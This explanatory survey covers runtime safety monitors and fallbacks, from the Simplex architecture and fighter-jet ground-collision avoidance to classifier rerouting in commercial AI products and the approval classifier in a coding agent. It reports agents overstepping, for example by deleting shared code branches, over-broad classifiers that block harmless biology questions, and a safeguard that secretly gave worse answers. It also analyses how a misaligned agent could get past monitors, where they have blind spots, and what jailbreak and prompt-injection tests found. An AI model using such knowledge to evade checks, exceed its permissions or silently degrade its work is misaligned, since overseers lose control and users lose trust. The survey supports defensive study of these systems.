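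This calculation assumes the car keeps a constant speed between checks, but an untrusted controller might accelerate. If it accelerated at 3 m/s² for half a second, the car would cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 m/s, and would then need 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at about 57 metres to be safe. The region also depends on the brakes. On a wet road where braking deceleration is only 2.5 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 80 metres, and a monitor designed for dry roads would switch too late.

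If the model of the car is right, the guarantee holds whatever the primary controller does, even if it is trying to crash the car. A classifier's measured miss rate gives no such assurance against a misaligned model. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change the primary controller, but still advise having some confidence in that controller. Like any formal proof, the guarantee covers only the dangers that engineers have specified.

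### Switching back, and backups without a proof

In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently, so the car stops safely and never reaches its destination. Returning control to the primary controller as soon as the car is back inside the region could make the system switch back and forth rapidly. Phan and colleagues propose two stricter conditions. The monitor can simulate the primary controller some time ahead and return control only if no new switch would occur, or it can wait until the car is a set distance inside the boundary.

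Their system also retrains the primary controller while the backup is in control, penalising commands that would have left the recoverable region. They tested such a penalty on a simulated pendulum that a controller must keep upright, using two learning algorithms. In one version of the training, the backup replaced each unrecoverable command and the controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the controller received a penalty and the run ended safely. In tests from 1,000 new starting positions, the controllers trained on replacements gave an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. The task was simple, but the result suggests that a controller may not learn to avoid mistakes if the backup corrects them without a penalty.

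Verifying a backup in advance is often difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, check its plans while the machine is running instead. At each step:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The backup proposes a sequence that begins with this command and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as parked at the roadside.
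3. The monitor simulates the sequence and stores it if every state along the way is safe.
4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

If the monitor rejects a sequence or runs out of time, the machine continues with the one it stored earlier. In the braking example, suppose the car is 65 metres from the wall and the primary controller proposes to keep going. Driving on for half a second and then braking takes 50 metres, so the monitor accepts. It accepts again at 55 metres. At 45 metres it rejects the proposal, so the car follows the rest of the sequence stored at 55 metres, which is to brake. The car stops 5 metres from the wall.

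The proof is by induction. If the machine starts with a safe sequence, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe sequence, the machine always has one. The monitor must be correct and have an accurate model of the machine, but neither controller needs to be correct. A monitor that rejected everything would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about usefulness. If the primary controller gives only recoverable commands, and the backup and monitor find and accept a safe sequence whenever one exists, the primary controller always keeps control. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks acting alone caused a collision. With the monitor, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

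### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

F-16s have carried a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The pilot is the primary controller, and the backup can only roll the wings level and pull up at 5g. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take during this manoeuvre and compares it with a terrain map. If the path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

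Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. The instructor was shouting over the radio for the student to recover when the system pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. To set the timing, researchers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that an activation would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A backup can wait this long only if it acts quickly and reliably.

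The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably from a later count. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these F-16 deaths. Weber writes that the system will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s.

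The saves are good evidence that the backup works in service. The 98 percent figure is harder to judge because it describes what the system can prevent, and because the laboratory helped develop the system. These sources don't report how many aircraft have crashed despite the system or how often it has intervened unnecessarily.

### Asking a mentor for help

Many tasks have no standard manoeuvre that engineers can verify, so the fallback may instead be a mentor, either a person or a trusted policy, who chooses the next action when the agent asks. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that uses such a mentor. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. At every step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent, and finds the plan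 with the highest expected reward in the worst case among those models. It defers to the mentor if that worst-case reward is zero, or if a randomly sampled estimate of the mentor's reward is sufficiently higher.

For any event E that has never happened, such as the deletion of a hospital's records, one possible model matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Past observations fit this model as well as they fit the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the model, so any plan that immediately causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then picks another plan or asks the mentor. A similar hypothesis about an unprecedented event gave the agent a loophole in the earlier argument about imitation, but this one makes the agent cautious.

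The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is the initial probability of the zero-reward model divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.9999999.

Nobody has to define E or be able to recognise it. But the agent must include the true world and the mentor's policy among the possibilities it considers, and E must be simple enough for the agent's models to represent. The mentor may still cause E, and the agent's caution can also keep it from doing something new and beneficial. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor, and that its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They give no limit on how long this takes, and in general, the agent requires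 too much computation to build.

#### How often the agent must ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does give rates. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

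They first prove that, without further assumptions on the mentor's policy, any agent that asks the mentor on a shrinking share of steps has worst-case regret approaching 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, situations fall into many groups, and the right action in one group gives no information about the right action in the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most groups, and the small risks from guessing add up to near-certain catastrophe.

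Their positive result requires two main assumptions. The mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, with the drop in safety at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. To learn which policies in the class fit the mentor, their agent asks the mentor for help at random on a small share of steps. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has never shown it in a similar enough situation.

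If n features describe each situation, the bound on regret over T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table shows these terms for a million steps, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Features | Regret term | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
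| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten features, the last figure would fall to 10 percent only after 10⁴² steps. These are worst-case limits, so a real agent might need much less help. But they provide little assurance for a task such as medicine, where many features matter. The result also compares the agent only with its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

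In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study environments where an action can permanently change what happens next. They prove that total regret, now measured in reward, and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. An early catastrophe that ended all future reward would add regret proportional to the number of steps, so such catastrophes must become rare.

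In Cohen and Hutter's model and in the 2024 model, the mentor answers within the same step. A real mentor takes time to answer, and the system may leave the recoverable region while it waits. If a person needs three seconds to respond, a car at 20 m/s travels 60 metres before it starts braking. It needs another 40 metres to stop, so it must ask for help at least 100 metres from the wall.

### Language-model agents

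There is no agreed recoverable region for an agent that sends emails, edits files and makes payments. The agent's state would have to include what other people have read and how they responded. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that designers cannot list all of an agent's possible failures in advance. According to *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026), how to adapt Simplex to such agents is still an open question.

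Several projects in 2026 use the Simplex structure without its full guarantee. *ADMITBench* (2026) tests language models' advice on industrial operations, with a separate evaluator deciding whether each proposed action is admissible. The paper states that this design does not inherit the formal guarantees of Simplex. In *GURU* (2026), Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues describe their company's system for engineering and operations, in which learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. On unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share of airflow simulations that ran successfully rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent. This is good evidence that the system is useful, but it does not measure how often the checks stop a dangerous action.

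This approach is most promising where the agent's work has a reliable physical model. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want the AI model to describe the world in explicit terms, such as objects and their positions, so that a verified monitor has something definite to check. They acknowledge that writing the specifications and keeping the description accurate are unsolved problems.

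Another option is to check a whole plan while refusing is still safe. *Soteria* (2026) verifies a plan against written rules before the agent calls any tool. If a monitor later blocks a call, the plan can provide another route to the goal, which most monitors cannot do. But if *Soteria* cannot fully verify a plan after a fixed number of attempts, it proceeds with the best partly verified plan. A more conservative design would refuse at that point, since the agent has not changed anything yet.

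#### Undoing an agent's actions

Without a recoverable region, designers can try to keep every step reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which software can always restore by deleting recent text, from the outside world, where recovery depends on what the agent did. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring the world exactly. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public post fails the third condition if anyone has read it.

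They rated the reversibility of 536 tools that agents can use, on a five-level scale. In these draft ratings, 115 of the 203 tools that change something fell into the least reversible class. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 ratings with AI assistance, agreeing with 75 and judging 67 tools less reversible and 6 more reversible than the draft had. The review was not independent, but it suggests that the draft may overstate how reversible the tools are.

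Restoring even a perfect backup can do damage if someone else has made changes since it was taken. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit also erased another writer's later edit. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but the program left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created could also erase a row that someone had later added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, even though that person's work was lost.

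In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that, before the agent makes a call, looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it. The gate scores each step from 0 to 1 and blocks the call if the lowest score is below 0.8. The gate resembles Black-Box Simplex, but it relies on a hand-written list of undo steps and does not simulate the state after the call, so it cannot prove that recovery will work.

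They tested the gate with six small and mid-sized models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The weak model Qwen3-8B's airline score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. The stronger Qwen3.5-27B's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and its shop score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, probably because customers often want irreversible changes and the gate refuses those too. The scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show how much harm the gate prevented.

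#### Staging and human approval

*Staging* delays the outside effects of an agent's actions so that less has to be undone. *Atomix* (2026) groups an agent's tool calls into a transaction and holds irreversible effects until the transaction is complete. If the agent abandons the task, it discards the held effects and tries to reverse any others. *Cordon* (2026) checks a task's staged effects together, which could reveal harm that no single call shows. In the customer records example, the agent would copy all million records and delete the originals only after a checker had compared the two tables. Until the deletion, the system can refuse to continue as safely as a chatbot can refuse a request.

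Some tasks are hard to stage because the agent may need a real result, such as a booking number, before it can plan the next step, or because the data may change while the system holds back the effects. Staging also can't help once the system has released an email or payment.

A person can approve the irreversible steps but may receive many requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have required it 1,895 times, so rating reversibility did not reduce the number of requests. Their rules flagged all 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack, compared with 18 for the simpler rule, but only because they treated web visits as a possible way to leak data. No person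 answered these requests, so the replay does not show whether people would have decided correctly. Approval is easiest to use just before the system releases staged effects, because the reviewer can see the whole change and the system can wait without leaving the work half done.

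## Classifiers and fallback models in commercial AI products

When a classifier flags a request, several AI products already pass it to a weaker model. Coding agents need a different design because their commands can delete files or disrupt a live service, so a classifier has to check each risky action before the agent takes it.

The fullest public record is for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and its successors Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Each has a counterpart called Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Any difference in performance between the two therefore measures how much the safeguards reduce performance.

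### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose a chemist asks Fable 5.2 how to change a molecule so that it binds better to a receptor in the heart, and attaches a research paper. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the system would probably handle the request like this:

1. Classifiers check the chemist's message and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The paper could trigger a block even if the message alone would not.
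2. The biology classifier flags the request, because molecular design can serve both medicine and weapons.
3. The system runs the same request again on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.
4. The chemist sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer names Opus 5.
5. Opus 5 handles the rest of the conversation unless the chemist selects Fable again. The classifier may then fire a second time, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

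If Opus 5's own safeguards also block the request, the chemist can only edit the message and try again. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Developers who build on the model have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns only a reason for stopping.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the Opus models' own fallbacks. The table shows what happens to a flagged request in each area.

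| Area of the request | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a trusted model for biology and an untrusted one for cyberattacks. Anthropic explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant biological risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so it needs a fallback for biology.

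The last row concerns distillation by competitors, who could train their own models on Claude's reasoning. Fable 5 at first passed suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8. The current rules block attempts to extract the reasoning instead of passing them on, probably because a weaker Claude model's reasoning would also be worth copying.

A false alarm can cost the user money as well as lower the quality of the response. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, to discourage coordinated attacks on the classifiers. It does this only in biology, distillation and frontier model development, where it reports its lowest false alarm rates.

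### The safety margin

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, almost all biology queries went to Opus 4.8. A journalist's question, "What is protein?", triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision by saying that a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It also uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why precision is difficult. Scientists had to isolate toxic components of snake venom to develop the drug, and a request for help with that work could look much like a poisoner's.

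The *safety margin* is the set of requests that the classifier rejects even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts requests into harmless, ambiguous and harmful ones. The classifier is meant to block the ambiguous and harmful requests, and the margin extends the block to some harmless ones, so a request must look very clearly safe to pass. This has the same effect as a very low threshold. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets only slightly past the boundary will usually reach harmless content.

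Users lose less from a wide margin when the fallback is good. If Opus's answer is worth 80 percent of Fable's, a false alarm loses the user a fifth as much value as an outright refusal would. By the earlier formula, the best threshold is then also about a fifth of what it would be with refusals, provided that a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Its earlier cascade had refused only about 0.05 percent of traffic, but that figure was not measured by session, and the cascade covered a much narrower range of topics. For most users the loss was small. Even with the fallback on, Fable 5 scored four points above Opus 4.8 on a general index of model ability, according to *Behold Mythos!*. A biologist, however, would have encountered the fallback in nearly every work-related session.

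Outside researchers soon reported a way to bypass the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic retrained the classifier, which then flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Fable 5, unavailable since 12 June because of US export controls, returned on 1 July, and some users thought it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that an outside benchmarking firm found the model was the same as before, but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

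In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. With advice from experts, it rewrote the classifier's constitution (the list of allowed and forbidden content) to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable could now interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms and help healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

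The 85 percent figure measures usefulness but not safety. A classifier that rejects fewer requests may have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or it may accept more of both. Anthropic attributes the change to the classifier getting better at telling them apart, and says it checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Miss rates from before and after retraining would have shown which explanation is right.

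Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, but expected fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch. Fable 5.1 still scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. paddo attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on unrelated tasks.

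Professional biologists face a greater burden. They have to apply for verified access or accept a weaker model, because Fable is not recommended for biology research or drug development under the current rules.

### A safeguard that users could not see

One of Fable 5's original safeguards, which covered help with developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure, worked differently. Fable still answered flagged requests itself, but the system deliberately made the answers less effective and did not tell the user. In the original *System Card*, Anthropic noted that recent models can speed up their own development, and argued that the safeguard would avoid helping the developers most willing to break Anthropic's terms of service. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

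The objection was more to the secrecy than to the restriction. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, calling them frustrating but consistent. But Understanding AI reports that he called a model that secretly gives worse answers "categorically misaligned".

The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would replace the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation of why it had hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time, and the company had wanted to release the model quickly. It also said that a hidden safeguard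 can target requests more narrowly, with very few false alarms.

This argument is valid but incomplete. An attacker learns something about where the boundary lies from every visible rejection, but a false alarm does more damage when it is hidden. An honest researcher who receives a weakened training program may conclude that the underlying idea was bad and abandon it. The researcher also has no reason to report the error, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways of finding false alarms, and outsiders could hardly have checked the 0.03 percent estimate. With a visible fallback, the researcher knows that Opus wrote the program and can look for help elsewhere.

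### OpenAI's rerouting of cybersecurity requests

OpenAI had introduced a fallback of this kind four months earlier. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for a new coding model. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was highly dangerous in cybersecurity, but applied the stricter safeguards because it could not rule this out.

The monitor has two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a text concerns cybersecurity, with a threshold low enough to catch at least 90 percent of such texts. A reasoning model then sorts these into low-risk, high-risk and harmful categories. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 77.8 percent of the high-risk or harmful user prompts and 88.8 percent of the high-risk or harmful model responses. Only 24.1 percent of the responses it flagged belonged in those categories. The set included borderline cases and texts that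 an earlier version had missed, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic. Testers also found universal jailbreaks for the reasoning model, and OpenAI relied on its other safeguards to contain the risk.

When the monitor detected high-risk use, the system could send traffic to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the check applied to accounts. Developers whose work looked suspicious could have their requests rerouted, and regained access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. Checking accounts makes sense if the danger is a long campaign in which no single request looks harmful, and OpenAI's threat model emphasises campaigns. However, it can send harmless requests from the same person to the weaker model. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

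This fallback was also hard to notice at first. Only a test version of the command-line program notified users of rerouting, although developers could check their request logs to see which model had responded. OpenAI promised notices in its other programs within days.

OpenAI stopped switching models by default with the GPT-5.6 models, released in mid-2026. The system holds a suspicious request for an additional check, then either continues with the strong model's answer or tells the user it cannot show the content. A user who does not want to wait may be able to retry with Luna, a faster and weaker model that does not use these extra checks. OpenAI promises that this option will not switch models silently. An honest user therefore mostly loses time rather than answer quality. After many risky requests, though, the checks may temporarily apply to everything the account sends to the two stronger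 models, including questions unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

### Why the weaker model counts as safe

These rerouting systems mainly guard against malicious users. Companies trust the fallback model because it is less capable, which applies the inability argument to a whole model. Opus 5 need not be better than Fable at recognising a poisoner if it can give the poisoner less help. paddo notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, the fallback model gave the final answer in every successful attack. That result is acceptable only if the fallback's best answer is not dangerous, so the design depends on testing what the weaker model can do.

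The commercial record is good evidence that a company can run such classifiers on every request, keep most sessions unaffected and narrow the filter after release. It also includes real figures for the downsides. It is much weaker evidence about a model that tries to cause harm.

The classifiers mainly detect dangerous subjects. A misaligned model could do harm while answering an innocent request, for example by deliberately putting a flaw into an accounting program. The conversation would not involve weapons or hacking, so it would not trigger a switch to the fallback model.

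Anthropic found similarly low levels of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5. Rerouting a request from Fable to Opus, the fallback, therefore reduces capability without any measured improvement in alignment. If a fault in Anthropic's training had given Fable a harmful goal, Opus might well share it.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Classifiers for coding agents are closer to the problem of an untrusted model, because the agent's judgement is in doubt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and many stopped reading them closely. In *auto mode*, a classifier makes the decision instead of the user.

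Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may go beyond what the user wanted, make an honest mistake, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. The company tuned the classifier for the first two, using its own internal incidents. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository.

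The system lets the agent read and search files freely. It also allows edits inside the project folder without a check, because version control lets the user review them. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a set of written rules.

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same evidence again, reasoning step by step before deciding. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. This prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the decision and keeps text planted in a web page from reaching the classifier. However, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot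 determine whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

| Stage | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms but also approves some dangerous actions that the first had caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful those actions are. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 false alarms for every extra miss, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than 780 times as bad as a false alarm. It is probably worthwhile if the missed action deletes a scratch file, but probably not if it deletes a customer database.

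With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a code change does not give permission to overwrite its history.

#### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the system tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. The agent needs to be able to continue after a block because even a low false alarm rate adds up. At 0.4 percent, a session with 200 checked actions has about a 55 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so a system that stopped at the first block would often fail to finish long tasks.

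Claude Code's auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The researchers replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected these commands 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

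The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. But real users approve 97 percent of permission requests, so habit probably explains much of the result. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

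These figures raise doubts about the last fallback, in which the system hands the decision to a person after repeated blocks. In the experiment, people were far worse than the classifier at spotting danger, though a person who knows about the blocks may take more care. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes but 3 percent of single permission requests, which suggests that they judge better when they see a whole plan and rarely have to decide.

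#### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent of these attacks, down from 12 percent. It also missed fewer of the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement extended beyond the examples the classifier was given.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks through planted instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09 percent of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. A similar automatic reviewer in OpenAI's agent clearly reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, from 19.03 percent of attempts to 5.83 percent.

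BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much less favourable result from a stress test of 128 scenarios, which varied how much an action would affect and how risky the surrounding system was. Auto mode failed to stop 81 percent of the actions that went beyond the user's permission, and blocked 19.8 percent of the legitimate ones. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70.3 percent among the kinds of action that the classifier checks. The test concentrated on the hardest question for the classifier, how far the user's permission extends, so its miss rate is not an estimate for everyday work. It does show that a figure of 11 or 17 percent is a poor guide for users whose tasks differ from the ones tested.

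#### An agent that means harm

Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier would also help against a misaligned agent, which couldn't use excuses to persuade it. But the published miss rates are a poor guide to that case. The classifier missed 17 percent of dangerous actions by overeager agents, which don't try to disguise what they are doing. If each attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of passing, an agent that made three harmful attempts would succeed at least once about 43 percent of the time. The real chance could be higher, because the agent is given a reason for each block and can take it into account.

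The classifier is also a Claude model, so it might share the agent's faults. Anthropic does not currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. It does not offer auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

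## Training one model to imitate the filtered system

A filtered system takes a lot of computation because it writes and checks several outputs for each one it returns. At the rejection rates Redwood saw during filtering, each answer took about as much computation as 2.2 to 2.8 runs of the generator, including the classifier, and a violent scene could take many more.

Distillation can reduce the filtered system to one run of one model. Engineers train a *student* model to write directly what the filtered system, the *teacher*, would have returned. They can fine-tune the student on accepted outputs, or use reinforcement learning with rewards from the classifier.

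### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

1. Engineers collect prompts like those the student will receive in use.
2. The filtered system answers each prompt, and engineers save the accepted output.
3. They train the student to give the saved outputs a higher probability, token by token.

The training loss is the average of −log S(y), where S(y) is the probability the student gives to a saved output y. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the filtered system's.

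Injuries that the classifier misses become training examples for the student. At Redwood's estimated rate of 2.2 injuries per 100,000 outputs, a million saved outputs would include about 22 injuries. They would probably resemble one another, because a classifier tends to miss the same kinds of harm repeatedly. *Redwood Research's current project* describes a story, accepted by an early version of the classifier, in which a character aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger. The story continues, "It had the effect that you'd expect." From enough examples like this, the student could learn to describe injuries indirectly.

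The student trains only on accepted outputs, so it has to learn what to avoid from the absence of injuries in its training data. It may generalise wrongly to unfamiliar prompts.

### Reinforcement learning with the classifier as reward

1. The student writes an output for a prompt.
2. The classifier scores the output for harm.
3. The training algorithm makes outputs with low harm scores more likely and outputs with high scores less likely.
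4. A penalty for diverging from the original generator helps preserve the quality of the writing.

Suppose the student loses c points of reward for each rejected output, and the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the generator. If G(y) is the generator's probability for an output y, the best student gives accepted outputs probabilities proportional to G(y) and rejected outputs probabilities proportional to G(y) × e^(−c/λ). As c/λ grows, this student approaches the filtered policy. With c/λ = 10, on a prompt where the classifier rejects half of the generator's outputs, even the best student would write a rejected output about once in 22,000 attempts.

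Reinforcement learning can also make the classifier's mistakes much more common. If the classifier gives a rare harmful sentence an unusually low harm score and the penalty for divergence is weak, training can make that sentence the student's usual answer. The same over-optimisation occurs in best-of-n sampling, but training makes it a permanent part of the student's behaviour.

### Why the safety guarantee is lost

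Even a student that imitates the filtered system very closely does not inherit its safety guarantee. The *total variation distance* between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. If F is the filtered policy, S the student and H the set of harmful outputs, then

S(H) ≤ F(H) + TV(F, S)

If the filtered system is harmful once in 100,000 outputs and the distance is at most 1 percent, the student's harm rate is at most 1.001 percent, about 1,000 times the teacher's rate. The distance alone gives no better limit, because a student could copy the teacher 99 percent of the time, write something harmful the other 1 percent, and still be within that distance.

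To guarantee a harm rate of 2 in 100,000, the distance would have to be at most 1 in 100,000. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per output would be enough. Language models have far larger divergences on long texts. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, and under Pinsker's inequality the distance could then be as large as 0.5.

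A limit on the likelihood ratio between the student and the filtered policy would preserve the guarantee up to a constant factor. Ordinary training does not enforce this limit, and checking it for each answer would require running the original generator and classifier again, using much of the compute that the student was meant to save.

These are worst-case limits, so a student's actual harm rate may be close to its teacher's. An imitation error is more likely to produce an awkward sentence than to injure someone. But engineers have to measure the student's harm rate directly, because they cannot infer it from the teacher's.

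### Keeping the classifier after distillation

Engineers can leave the classifier in place to check the student's outputs. If 99.9 percent of the outputs pass, the system needs about 1.001 draws per answer on average. Suppose instead that imitation errors make 1 percent of the student's outputs harmful, and that the classifier misses 1 in 1,224 of these, as in Redwood's test. Imitation errors would then cause harm about once in 120,000 outputs, in addition to any harm from mistakes the student learned from the classifier.

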